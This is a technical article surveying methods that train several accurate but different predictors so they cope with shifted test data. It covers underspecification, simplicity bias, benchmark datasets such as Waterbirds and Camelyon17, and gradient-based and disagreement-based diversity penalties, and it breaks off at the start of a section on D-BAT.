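# Training many accurate but different predictors to cope with shifted test data

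## Why one training set can support many accurate predictors

Supervised machine learning fits a predictor, a function from inputs to labels, to a set of labelled examples. Suppose the examples are photographs of cows and camels, and every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A predictor that recognises the animals scores 100% on these photographs, and so does one that recognises only grass and sand. The two would give different labels to a cow in the desert. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use this case to motivate one of a family of diversification methods. These methods train a set of predictors that all fit the examples but rely on different patterns in them, so that at least one may still work when the photographs change. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is then enough to choose between the animal predictor and the background predictor.

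Lee and colleagues also give a real example from a collection of chest X-rays. Many of its images of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A network can learn to detect drains, which makes it less accurate on untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis.

### The basic terms

Ordinary training looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows with the error on one example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the result as

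$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{P}}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

Here θ denotes the predictor's parameters, x an input, y its label, ℓ the loss, and P̂ the training examples, weighted equally. The procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). "Risk" is the expected loss over a whole distribution, and the average loss over the training examples estimates it.

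ERM aims for low risk on new data from the same distribution as the training set, and the usual held-out sample from that distribution measures this risk. A shifted test domain is test data from a different distribution, also called out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Often the shift changes only the proportions of the groups that make up the data. Lee and colleagues model training and test data as mixtures of the same groups with different weights, so cows on sand may be absent from the training data but common in the test data.

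A spurious feature is a pattern that predicts the label in training but not in the shifted test domain. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the predictor's intended use. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of photographs of birds against blue skies. If the bird's shape and the sky predict the training labels equally well, the same photographs could just as well support a task in which the label refers to the sky. A training set has a complete correlation when the spurious feature predicts every training label. No training example then separates the spurious feature from the intended one, and a predictor that uses only the spurious feature can reach zero training loss.

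The wider condition is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline (the data, model and fitting procedure together) underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar risk on held-out data. Their smallest example is an epidemic model with two parameters. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Case counts from those weeks determine only the difference between β and 1/D. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives growth of 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. In their simulation, two such pairs fitted the early data identically but forecast peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

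### The set of near-optimal predictors

Lee and colleagues give the collection of equally good answers a formal definition. Let F be all the predictors that a given architecture can represent and L(f) the risk of predictor f on the training distribution. The ε-optimal set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

for some small ε. The animal classifier and the background classifier both belong to it, even at ε = 0.

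A held-out sample of the training distribution doesn't help choose among the members. Take the risk to be the error rate. Two members can differ on an input only if at least one of them is wrong there, and each is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs, so they differ on at most 2ε of them. At ε = 1%, two members disagree on at most about 200 of 10,000 held-out photographs, and their accuracies differ by at most about one percentage point. A larger sample would measure that gap more precisely, but only for familiar photographs, such as cows on grass. If background and label are completely correlated in training, there may be no gap. The 2ε bound is small only when ε is near zero. With noisy labels, two predictors of equal risk can disagree even on many familiar inputs, and their expected accuracy on held-out data is still the same.

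The set is also far too large to search. Lee and colleagues shrink it by treating two predictors as the same if they give the same answer on every input in an unlabelled sample from the shifted domain. With n unlabelled images and two classes, at most 2ⁿ distinct predictors remain. That is still a great many, but each is now a finite list of answers that a program can compare. The choice of unlabelled images also determines which differences count. If every unlabelled cow stands on grass, the animal classifier and the background classifier count as the same predictor.

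Statisticians already used the term Rashomon set for the near-optimal predictors of a single problem, and predictive multiplicity for the conflicting answers those predictors give on individual cases. D'Amour and colleagues describe both concepts as closely related to their own work. Both concepts concern only the training distribution. The two cow-and-camel predictors never conflict on that distribution, so neither concept would reveal a problem, but the predictors conflict on half of all inputs in a domain where animals and backgrounds are paired at random. The ε-optimal set on its own is a Rashomon set, and Lee and colleagues describe their version as extending it to the setting with unlabelled data from a second distribution.

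Searching for many near-optimal predictors instead of one helps only if at least one of them works in the shifted domain. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) assume that H*ₜ, the set of predictors that are optimal on the training domain, shares at least one member with H*ₒₒd, the set that are optimal on the shifted domain. ERM returns some member of H*ₜ, but that predictor need not be in H*ₒₒd, so its loss in the shifted domain can be as high as that of the worst member of H*ₜ.

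The assumption that some near-optimal predictor ignores the spurious feature can fail. D'Amour and colleagues call it a structural failure when a predictor must use the spurious feature to be optimal in training. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink with which doctors had marked suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, in which case a predictor that ignored the ink would be less accurate on the training distribution and fall outside the near-optimal set. Structural failure can be hard to distinguish from ambiguity in practice. Lee and colleagues cite a study of X-rays, in which the spurious feature is a chest drain, as a case of ambiguity, while D'Amour and colleagues cite the same study as a case of structural failure. The failure is structural only if the lung alone is less informative than the lung and the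 drain together.

### Simplicity bias

Repeated training may never produce the animal classifier, because gradient-based training strongly favors some near-optimal predictors over others instead of choosing among them at random. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduces datasets built to measure this bias.

Each input in Shah and colleagues' synthetic data is a list of numbers, several of which can each predict the label perfectly on their own. In a "linear" coordinate, positive examples lie above zero and negative ones below, so one cut separates them. In a "5-slab" coordinate, the two classes alternate in five bands, and separating them takes a boundary of four linear pieces. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the minimum number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that reaches optimal accuracy with that feature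 alone, so fewer pieces mean a simpler feature. This count is exact for the synthetic coordinates, but for images they work by analogy, with handwritten digits in place of the linear coordinate and pictures of vehicles in place of the slabs.

Researchers tested which coordinates a trained network used by randomly shuffling a coordinate's values among examples. This breaks the link between that coordinate and the label without changing the rest of the input. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the network's ranking score (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect) to 0.5, while shuffling all the slab coordinates together left it at 1.0. The same happened with 249 slab coordinates and a single linear one. Networks trained on the same amount of data without the linear coordinate reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so the networks had the capacity to learn them.

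Simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even when the test data come from the training distribution. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear coordinate until it could predict only 95% of the labels, while the 7-slab coordinates could predict all of them. The networks still used only the linear coordinate and scored about 94 to 95% on the test data.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, on data with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and noise in the rest. Training leaves the weights on the linear coordinate larger than those on the slab by a factor of roughly the square root of the input dimension. Such proofs have relied on specially structured data. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the theory to data that is not linearly separable, though still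 for small networks. The evidence is weaker on real images than on synthetic ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, redefine the bias as dependence on a low-dimensional projection of the input, and find it in models trained on photographs of objects and of birds. A low-dimensional projection may still carry several features, so this is a weaker finding than the all-or-nothing reliance seen in the synthetic data. Shah and colleagues themselves describe the idea that spurious features tend to be the simple ones as a hypothesis. It is plausible for backgrounds and textures, and a method that searches for more complex features depends on it.

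### What changes when only the random seed changes

D'Amour and colleagues instead looked for variation. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The training runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training such as the initial weights. They tested each copy on ordinary held-out images and on stress tests, which probe behaviour that an ordinary test leaves out. Four of the stress tests applied an artificial corruption at its highest strength. A fifth, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

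| Test | Mean accuracy of the 50 predictors | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The spread was about twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on the ordinary test was almost no help in predicting which copies would cope with corruption, as the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero. Two copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images, though part of that rise comes from low accuracy, since two predictors that are mostly wrong can make many different mistakes.

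This seems to conflict with the work on simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues found that sets of independently trained networks still relied only on the simplest feature, and Teney and colleagues found the same with 32 networks on a harder collage of four pictures. The figures in the table partly reconcile these results. Pixelation lowered the copies' average accuracy by about 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points, so the copies shared a weakness and the seed changed only its severity. ImageNet also contains many partial cues, which a network can weigh in many ways without losing accuracy, whereas the synthetic data contain one feature far simpler than the others, and networks come to rely on it whatever the seed.

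Seeds had a larger effect in a second case study, in which D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. They measured how closely each copy's association of professions with men or women tracked American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across seeds, while accuracy on the task stayed nearly constant. So when a shortcut adds little to training accuracy, chance may determine how much a model relies on it. D'Amour and colleagues call their protocol a conservative indicator because it isn't designed to explore the whole near-optimal set. Variation between seeds proves that the set has more than one member, but a lack of variation is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Anyone who wants the animal classifier therefore has to train for it deliberately.

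### The datasets

Most tests of diversification methods use a handful of datasets, which differ in how much the experimenter knows about the rival features.

Dominoes are pictures made of two smaller pictures, one above the other. In Shah and colleagues' version, one class pairs a handwritten zero from the MNIST collection with a car from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and the other pairs a handwritten one with a truck. The training set has 50,000 such pairs, and each digit always appears with the same type of vehicle. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone and made no use of the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% when trained only on the vehicles. Pagliardini and colleagues use this pairing and a second one, in which the lower, more complex half is an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. For the shifted test domain,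 experimenters pair the halves at random and label each picture by its complex half, so a predictor that reads only the digit scores 50%. Because both features are known, anyone can measure which one a predictor uses. However, the task is artificial, because only the experimenter's decision makes the truck the "real" object.

Waterbirds is closer to natural photographs. Sagawa and colleagues made it by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds from another collection, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are forests. In training, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the 4,795 training images by group: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The appendix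 of Lee and colleagues assigns these counts to the wrong groups. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

The correlation is therefore strong but incomplete. A predictor that used only the background would get 240 training images wrong, so a small enough ε excludes it. ERM can still do badly on some groups. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, an ERM network fitted the training set perfectly, including the minority groups, and averaged 97.3% accuracy on test data in the training proportions, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure on Waterbirds because images with matching backgrounds dominate the average, which hides low accuracy on the minority groups.

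Lee and colleagues made the task harder by deleting the two minority groups from the training set, so bird type and background are completely correlated in the remaining 4,555 images. They call the result Waterbirds-CC. As the sample from the shifted domain, they use the original validation images without labels, in which each type of bird is split evenly between the backgrounds.

Camelyon17 contains a spurious feature that nobody designed. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, builds the dataset from 50 annotated slides of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Each input is a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, labelled by whether its central 32 by 32 region contains any tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals and the test set has 85,054 patches from another hospital, with equal numbers of tumour and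 normal patches. A fifth hospital supplies 34,904 patches for validation, and a later extension adds unlabelled patches.

In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), an ordinary network trained on Camelyon17 scored 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on the two hospitals it had not seen. Staining varies between slides and between hospitals and is an obvious possible cause, but the dataset has no label for the feature that misleads a predictor. A good score on Camelyon17 is therefore weaker evidence about why a method worked than a good score on dominoes, though it is stronger evidence that the method is useful in practice.

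### The steps of the task

Each predictor must first fit the training labels about as well as an ERM network does, because a predictor can easily differ from the others just by being inaccurate. Making the predictors differ then requires a way to measure difference. One can compare the parts of the input to which each predictor responds, or compare their answers on unlabelled inputs from outside the training distribution. The next choice is whether to select one predictor or combine several. Selection requires information that the training set lacks, but a few labels from the shifted domain are often enough. The last step is to check that the predictors rely on different features, and that the selected or combined predictor beats an ordinary network on data that wasn't used to make the choice.

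## Making predictors differ through their input gradients

The input gradient of a predictor is the derivative of its output with respect to each part of its input. For a photograph, each pixel's gradient is the rate at which the score for "cow" changes as that pixel becomes brighter. A network that relies on grass has large gradients over the grass and small ones over the animal. Two networks with similar gradients on the same photograph respond to the same parts of it, so penalizing that similarity pushes them towards different parts. In its first form, this approach computes the penalty from the training inputs alone and needs no unlabelled set.

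For example, each input could consist of two numbers, the first for the background (1 for grass, −1 for sand) and the second for the animal (1 for a cow, −1 for a camel). In the training data the two always agree, so every cow is (1, 1) and every camel is (−1, −1). Each predictor computes a weighted sum of the two numbers and answers "cow" if the sum is positive. A predictor's input gradient is then its pair of weights.

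| Pair of predictors | Gradients | Dot product | Squared cosine | Scores at (1, 1) | Scores at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
| Orthogonal | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 |

The dot product multiplies the gradients entry by entry and adds the results, here 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The squared cosine divides the square of the dot product by the product of the gradients' squared lengths, so it depends only on their directions and lies between 0 and 1.

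All four predictors give identical scores on the training data. The point (1, −1) is a camel on grass, where the features conflict. Both predictors in the similar pair classify it as a cow. The two predictors in the orthogonal pair disagree, and the one that uses only the animal feature correctly classifies it as a camel.

### The training objective

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues built a training method on this comparison. Their predictors share a feature extractor f, which turns an input x into a list of numbers h = f(x). The extractor can be a large image network with fixed weights, or the identity function, which passes the pixels on unchanged. Each of n small classifiers g₁, …, gₙ then maps h to a score for every class. The similarity of two classifiers at h is the dot product of their gradients:

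$$\delta_{ij}(h) = \nabla_h g_i^{\star}(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j^{\star}(h)$$

The star marks the score of the class that the classifier ranks first. The derivative is with respect to h, so the penalty compares responses to pixels only when the extractor is the identity function. With an image network it compares responses to that network's features. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{R}(g_i\circ f)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_{ij}(h^k)$$

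The first term sums the training losses of the n predictors, as in ERM. The second sums the similarity of every pair of predictors at each of the K training points, weighted by λ.

All the classifiers train at the same time on the same batches of examples. They start from different random weights, because identical classifiers would receive identical updates and stay identical. The penalty adds computation because it depends on gradients, so minimizing it requires second derivatives. But the classifiers are small, and Teney and colleagues ran every experiment on one laptop.

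They could have pushed apart the networks' weights or internal activations instead. But reordering a network's hidden units changes both without changing a single answer, so neither would guarantee a different function. Input gradients describe the function itself, and a first-order Taylor expansion links them to predictions away from the training data. For an input with features h near a training point with features h_tr,

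$$g_i(h) \approx g_i(h_{\text{tr}}) + (h-h_{\text{tr}})\cdot\nabla_h g_i^{\star}(h_{\text{tr}})$$

The ERM term keeps the first part nearly equal across predictors. The second part differs between predictors whose gradients differ, and it grows with distance from the training point. In the example above, moving from (1, 1) to (1, −1), a step of (0, −2), changes the scores of the similar pair by −0.2 and −0.4, and those of the orthogonal pair by 0 and −2.

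The argument has two limits. If the function is curved, the approximation holds only near the training point. And the predictions separate only if the gradients differ along the direction from the training point to the new input, and this requirement caused problems later.

Teney and colleagues give another reason to expect the new predictors to be useful. If simplicity bias makes ERM return the simplest accurate predictor, any other accurate predictor must be more complex. The new predictors can therefore use complex features, but this is not evidence that those features are the intended ones.

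A dot product can also be negative, and the objective sets no lower bound on it, so two gradients that grew in opposite directions would keep lowering the loss. The ERM term partly prevents this. For example, gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a dot product of −1, but the second predictor misclassifies every training example. Geometry also limits how far many gradients can point away from one another, because the average cosine over all pairs of n gradients cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.016 for 64 predictors. Neither the ERM term nor this bound limits the size of opposing gradients along a direction in which the training data never vary.

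In their appendix, Teney and colleagues report several rectified versions of the penalty, which take, for example, the absolute value or the positive part of each gradient entry before multiplying, so the result cannot be negative. These versions performed about as well as the plain dot product, which suggests that strongly negative values were not responsible for the results. Squaring the entries failed completely, and cosine distances were no improvement.

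### Four-block collages

The clearest test uses collages of four small grey pictures, each of which predicts the training label perfectly. One picture shows a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, and another shows a 0 or 1 from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The other two show a pullover or a coat from Fashion-MNIST and a car or a truck from CIFAR-10. Teney and colleagues generated 51,200 training collages and four test sets. In each test set, only one picture matches the label and the other three are random, so a score of 50% means that the predictor does not use the matching picture. The extractor was the identity function, and each classifier was a network with two hidden layers of 16 units.

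The upper bounds come from training the same classifier on collages in which only one block carried information about the label. The other rows of the table give the accuracy, in percent, of the best predictor in the collection on each test set, averaged over five runs.

| Predictors | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 ordinary networks, different seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
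| 8 diversified | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 diversified | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 diversified | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

The ordinary networks still relied on the MNIST digit when trained with dropout, which hides random pixels during training, or with penalties on the size of gradients or scores. Their accuracy on the other three blocks stayed at 55% or below. The 96 diversified predictors came within four to seven points of every upper bound. Each column reports a different predictor, picked by its score on that test set, so these figures assume a perfect way of choosing from the collection.

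A table in the appendix shows how the best predictor for each test set, chosen from collections of 32, scored on the other test sets. The best predictor for MNIST scored 95.4% on MNIST, 49.6% on SVHN and 49.8% on CIFAR-10. The best for SVHN scored 79.3% on SVHN, 51.0% on MNIST and 51.4% on CIFAR-10. Teney and colleagues conclude that the predictors' features do not overlap. This is nearly right, but the best predictor for CIFAR-10 also scored 56.1% on Fashion-MNIST, a little above chance. The method does not guarantee this separation, and a predictor could mix a spurious feature with the intended one.

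The predictors had to be trained jointly. Teney and colleagues first trained them one after another, penalizing each for resembling the earlier ones. On the collages, each new predictor relied on another pixel of the same MNIST digit, and none relied on a different block, even after a very large number of rounds.

Sequential training had worked in a simpler setting. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made 5×5-pixel images that two separate rules classify perfectly. In one class, the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither holds. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned the corner rule every time. They then recorded where the first network's input gradients were largest and penalised a second network for having large gradients there. The second network learned the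 top-row rule. A third network, penalised on both sets of pixels, did no better than guessing.

Only seven pixels matter in those images, so a single penalty can cover the whole corner rule. A handwritten digit has many interchangeable pixels, which probably explains why the same idea stalled on the collages.

### Results on photographs

For photographs, Teney and colleagues placed the classifiers on top of a frozen ResNet. This network averages its features over the whole image, so the penalty compares gradients across feature channels rather than image positions. They also multiplied each gradient entry by the value of its feature before taking the dot product, because this worked better in practice.

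Biased Activity Recognition (BAR) contains photographs of six activities. Each activity appears in one kind of place in the training set and another in the test set. For example, the training photographs show climbing on rock, and the test photographs show climbing on ice. With 64 predictors, the penalty raised the best predictor's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1% and the average accuracy from 62.0% to 64.4%. Adding up the scores of all 64 gave 66.1% accuracy with the penalty and 63.1% without it.

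It is less clear that diversity produced the gain. A dot product also shrinks when the gradients shrink. For example, dividing both gradients of the similar pair by ten lowers their dot product from 0.74 to 0.0074 without changing their directions. Teney and colleagues therefore tested a penalty on the size of each predictor's own gradients, with no comparison between predictors. The best predictor trained this way scored 67.0%, 0.1 points lower than the best one trained with the diversity penalty. The combined score of its 64 predictors was 64.5%, which was also lower than with the diversity penalty. They tuned the weight of every penalty on the shifted test set, so the comparison is fair, but all the scores are probably higher than a user without test labels would get.

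PACS contains images of seven kinds of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth. The accuracy of the best of 64 predictors, averaged over the four test styles, improved from 82.9% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose most on cartoons (from 78.7% to 81.1%) and stayed at 96.2% on photographs.

Gains of this size could come from luck, since choosing the best of 64 scores on a test set partly selects for chance. To check this, Teney and colleagues took the predictor that scored best on the PACS art paintings and used it, without further training, to detect horses and people in a separate image collection, VLCS. Its area under the ROC curve was 79.66 out of 100. Chosen the same way, the best ordinary network reached 74.57 and the best network with a penalty on gradient size reached 74.10. A predictor that was merely lucky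 on the paintings would not be expected to do better on another collection, so this result is stronger evidence than the PACS scores, though it covers only one transfer between two datasets.

### Local independence

After writing their paper, Teney and colleagues learned that Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez had already described almost the same method in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (2018). Ross and colleagues wanted to show experts several separate rules that fit the same data, because an ordinary network tends to blend the rules into one that is hard to interpret. They call two predictors locally independent at x if small random changes to x cause statistically independent changes in their outputs.

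The definition leads to a penalty in a few steps. Add to x a small random vector δ, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. The output of predictor f_i changes by about δ · ∇f_i(x), which is itself a Gaussian random number. The changes in two predictors' outputs have a correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The mutual information between them, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is then

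$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1-\cos^2(\nabla f_i(x),\nabla f_j(x))\right)$$

It is zero exactly when the gradients are orthogonal, and about 2.0 in natural-log units for the similar pair in the first table. Ross and colleagues train all the predictors together and penalise the squared cosine between each pair's gradients, averaged over training inputs. Unlike the dot product, this penalty is smallest when the gradients are orthogonal, and shrinking the gradients does not reduce it.

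Local independence is more general than using separate inputs. In one test case from Ross and colleagues, one rule depends on the sign of 2xy and the other on the sign of x² − y². Both rules use both coordinates, but the gradients of these expressions, (2y, 2x) and (2x, −2y), are orthogonal at every point. Ross and colleagues trained two networks only on points where the rules agree, and each network came close to recovering one of the rules. An ordinary network learned a mixture of the two rules.

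A later paper reaches the same penalty from the question of how predictors extrapolate. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, consider a small step ε from x in the direction that raises predictor g fastest. If f and g generalise in completely different ways, the step should leave f unchanged. The change in f is approximately

$$f(x+\varepsilon\nabla g(x))-f(x)\approx \varepsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x)$$

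This is the dot product again. They normalised it to the squared cosine because that worked better in their experiments.

To simulate a shift, Ross and colleagues trained on the half of each dataset closest to the origin and tested on the half farthest from it. Ensembles of networks that differed only in their starting weights had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 on radar data (the Ionosphere set) and 0.92 on mushroom data. Averaging the predictions of locally independent networks instead raised both figures to 0.96. On three other datasets the gain was 0.01 or less.

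Another experiment involved predicting deaths among hospital patients from laboratory tests and vital signs. With 1,000 training records, the penalty improved the score from 0.684 to 0.711. With the full set of more than a million, it made no difference (0.750 with and without the penalty). This is consistent with the idea that the method helps when several different rules fit the training data.

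Comparing the hospital predictors also revealed that two of their inputs, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, contained most of the same information. Both are markers of kidney failure. Ordinary networks associated high creatinine with a slightly lower risk of death, which puzzled the two intensive-care clinicians who reviewed them. One of the locally independent networks associated it with higher risk, as expected.

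The squared cosine has its own drawbacks. With D-dimensional inputs, at most D gradients can be mutually orthogonal. The angle between gradients also depends on the units of each input variable, so Ross and colleagues first rescaled every variable to a common spread. Training took about 1.5 times as long as for ordinary networks.

### Gradients that point off the data manifold

Predictors with orthogonal gradients do not always give different answers. The cow-and-camel inputs could have a third number that is 0 in every possible photograph. The gradients (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) have a dot product and a squared cosine of 0, but two predictors with these gradients would give the same answer on every possible photograph, and both would rely entirely on the background.

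Images offer many such directions because natural photographs occupy only a small part, called the data manifold, of the space of all pixel grids. The 2018 paper by Ross and colleagues describes two ways the penalty can fail on images. Networks can place large gradients on pixels that never vary, or they can use alternate pixels, which gives them nearly the same information. The paper proposes first compressing the images with an autoencoder, a network that learns to encode inputs as a short list of numbers and reconstruct them, and then applying the penalty to that list.

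Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, kept the squared-cosine penalty and added a second one. They first use unlabelled inputs to fit a model of the manifold. The model can be an autoencoder or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. It supplies a function proj that maps any vector at x to its nearest counterpart along the manifold. The on-manifold penalty for a predictor is

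$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}} = \left\lVert \text{proj}(x,\nabla_x f(x)) - \nabla_x f(x)\right\rVert^2$$

In the three-number example, projection turns both gradients into (1, 0, 0), so each predictor receives a penalty of 1. Once training removes the third entry, the two gradients become identical and their squared cosine rises from 0 to 1. The predictors can then keep both penalties low only by using different features of real inputs.

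With PCA, the projection is a single matrix operation. With an autoencoder, Teney and colleagues pass the gradient through a linear approximation of the autoencoder at x. They first tried projecting the gradients and comparing only the projections, as Ross and colleagues suggested in 2019, but could not get networks with hidden layers to train well this way. The softer penalty trained easily and worked even with an imperfect model of the manifold.

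The on-manifold penalty greatly reduced the number of predictors needed on the collages. With eight predictors, the best scores on the four test sets averaged 62.5% for ordinary training, 63.0% with the squared cosine alone and 64.2% with the dot product alone. Adding the on-manifold penalty with an autoencoder raised the average to 76.2%. The input gradients then covered whole blocks of the collage instead of concentrating on isolated pixels, even though these networks had no built-in information about which pixels were neighbours.

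Teney and colleagues then switched off both penalties and trained each predictor further on masked images. Each pixel remained visible only to the predictor with the largest gradient there, which kept the predictors distinct. The eight predictors now reached 99.7% on MNIST, 90.9% on SVHN, 81.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 67.4% on CIFAR-10. The average was 84.8%, just below the upper bound of 85.5%. They also combined selected predictors into one by distillation.

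Two details qualify the comparison. In the 2021 paper, eight predictors with the dot product averaged 73.7%, about ten points more than the same penalty achieved in the later experiments. Those experiments used smaller networks and smoother images with adjusted contrast, so the penalty is evidently sensitive to such choices. The new method also got substantial help from its unlabelled data, which combined the training and test collages and therefore included every mixture of the four blocks. The method is more efficient, but it needs an unlabelled sample from the shifted domain.

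The evidence from real photographs is mixed. GQA is a collection of questions about pictures, and a companion test, GQA-OOD, separates questions with common answers from those with rare ones. Teney and colleagues trained sets of three predictors on the yes/no questions, using frozen image features with 2,048 channels. The best predictor's accuracy on rare-answer questions was 66.5% with ordinary training, 67.1% with the independence penalty and 72.5% with both penalties. The predictors also differed more in which parts of the pictures they used, as the rank correlation between their maps of important regions fell from 0.68 to 0.59.

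Some of that improvement is probably noise. As the number of predictors rose from 3 to 16, accuracy on rare-answer questions under both penalties varied between 69.1% and 72.5% with no clear trend. When Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment on the full range of questions, accuracy on rare answers fell slightly, from 35.6% to between 33.8% and 35.2% depending on the version of the method. The predictors used different parts of the pictures in that experiment too, so using different features was not enough to improve accuracy.

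### Whether a frozen encoder has already lost the feature

Pagliardini and colleagues object to applying the penalty on top of a pretrained encoder, as Teney and colleagues did for photographs in 2021. If simplicity bias has already led the encoder to discard information about the animal and keep the background, no penalty on the classifiers can recover that information, because each classifier is a function of the encoder's output h alone. This reasoning is correct, but how often encoders discard such information is an empirical question.

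The objection does not apply to the 2021 collages, because their extractor was the identity function. In the 2022 paper, Teney and colleagues repeated the collage experiment on features from an intermediate layer of a frozen ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. To check whether the encoder had discarded any of the four blocks, they trained classifiers on the frozen features with labels that depended on one block alone. These classifiers scored 100.0% on MNIST, 98.0% on SVHN, 92.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 89.9% on CIFAR-10, so the features retained information about all four blocks. An ordinary classifier on the same features still used only the digit and scored between 49.9% and 50.7% on the other blocks, so in this case the simplicity bias lay in the classifier. With both penalties, the best predictors reached an average of 85.8%, against an upper bound of 95.1%.

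This encoder, however, had the advantage of learning from a large and varied collection of photographs without the correlation between the blocks. An encoder trained on the biased data themselves is more likely to have lost useful features. Teney and colleagues used ten encoders of that kind for the Camelyon17 tissue images, and the gain in best accuracy ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points across them. So an encoder trained on biased data often retains useful features that its own classifier ignores, but the amount varies too much to rely on.

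Pagliardini and colleagues also tested the 2021 penalty on dominoes with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a 7 or 9 below. They trained two classifiers, once with a small convolutional encoder and once with the identity function. The pair did not learn both digits in either case. Settings that kept ordinary accuracy near 100% only slightly raised accuracy with the top digit randomised, and settings that raised it further reduced ordinary accuracy.

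The identity function discards nothing, so a lost feature cannot explain that failure. Pagliardini and colleagues attribute the failure to the many ways gradients can be orthogonal while encoding the same information, the problem the on-manifold penalty addresses. They also note that two classifiers may be too few, since Teney and colleagues used up to 96. Their experiment is therefore better evidence against using the plain gradient penalty with few predictors than against frozen encoders.

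Training the encoder together with the classifiers would not solve the problem. A shared encoder could copy one feature into several channels, one for each classifier, and the gradients would then be orthogonal even though every classifier relied on the same feature. Teney and colleagues therefore rule out fine-tuning a shared encoder with the independence penalty. The alternative is to give each predictor its own complete network and apply the penalty to the gradients with respect to the pixels. They did this for the small collage networks but left end-to-end training of larger ones to future work.

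## Training predictors one after another to disagree on unlabelled data

Two predictors can have orthogonal gradients and still give the same answer on every photograph. Comparing their answers directly avoids this problem, but this only works on inputs where accurate predictors can differ, and the training set has almost none. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, Pagliardini and colleagues presented Diversity-By-disAgreement Training (D-BAT), which therefore adds unlabelled inputs from outside the training distribution. D-BAT first trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one to fit the same labels while giving different answers on the unlabelled inputs. Each predictor is a complete network, so the second can still learn a feature that the first discarded.

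### From a worst-case bound to a training objective

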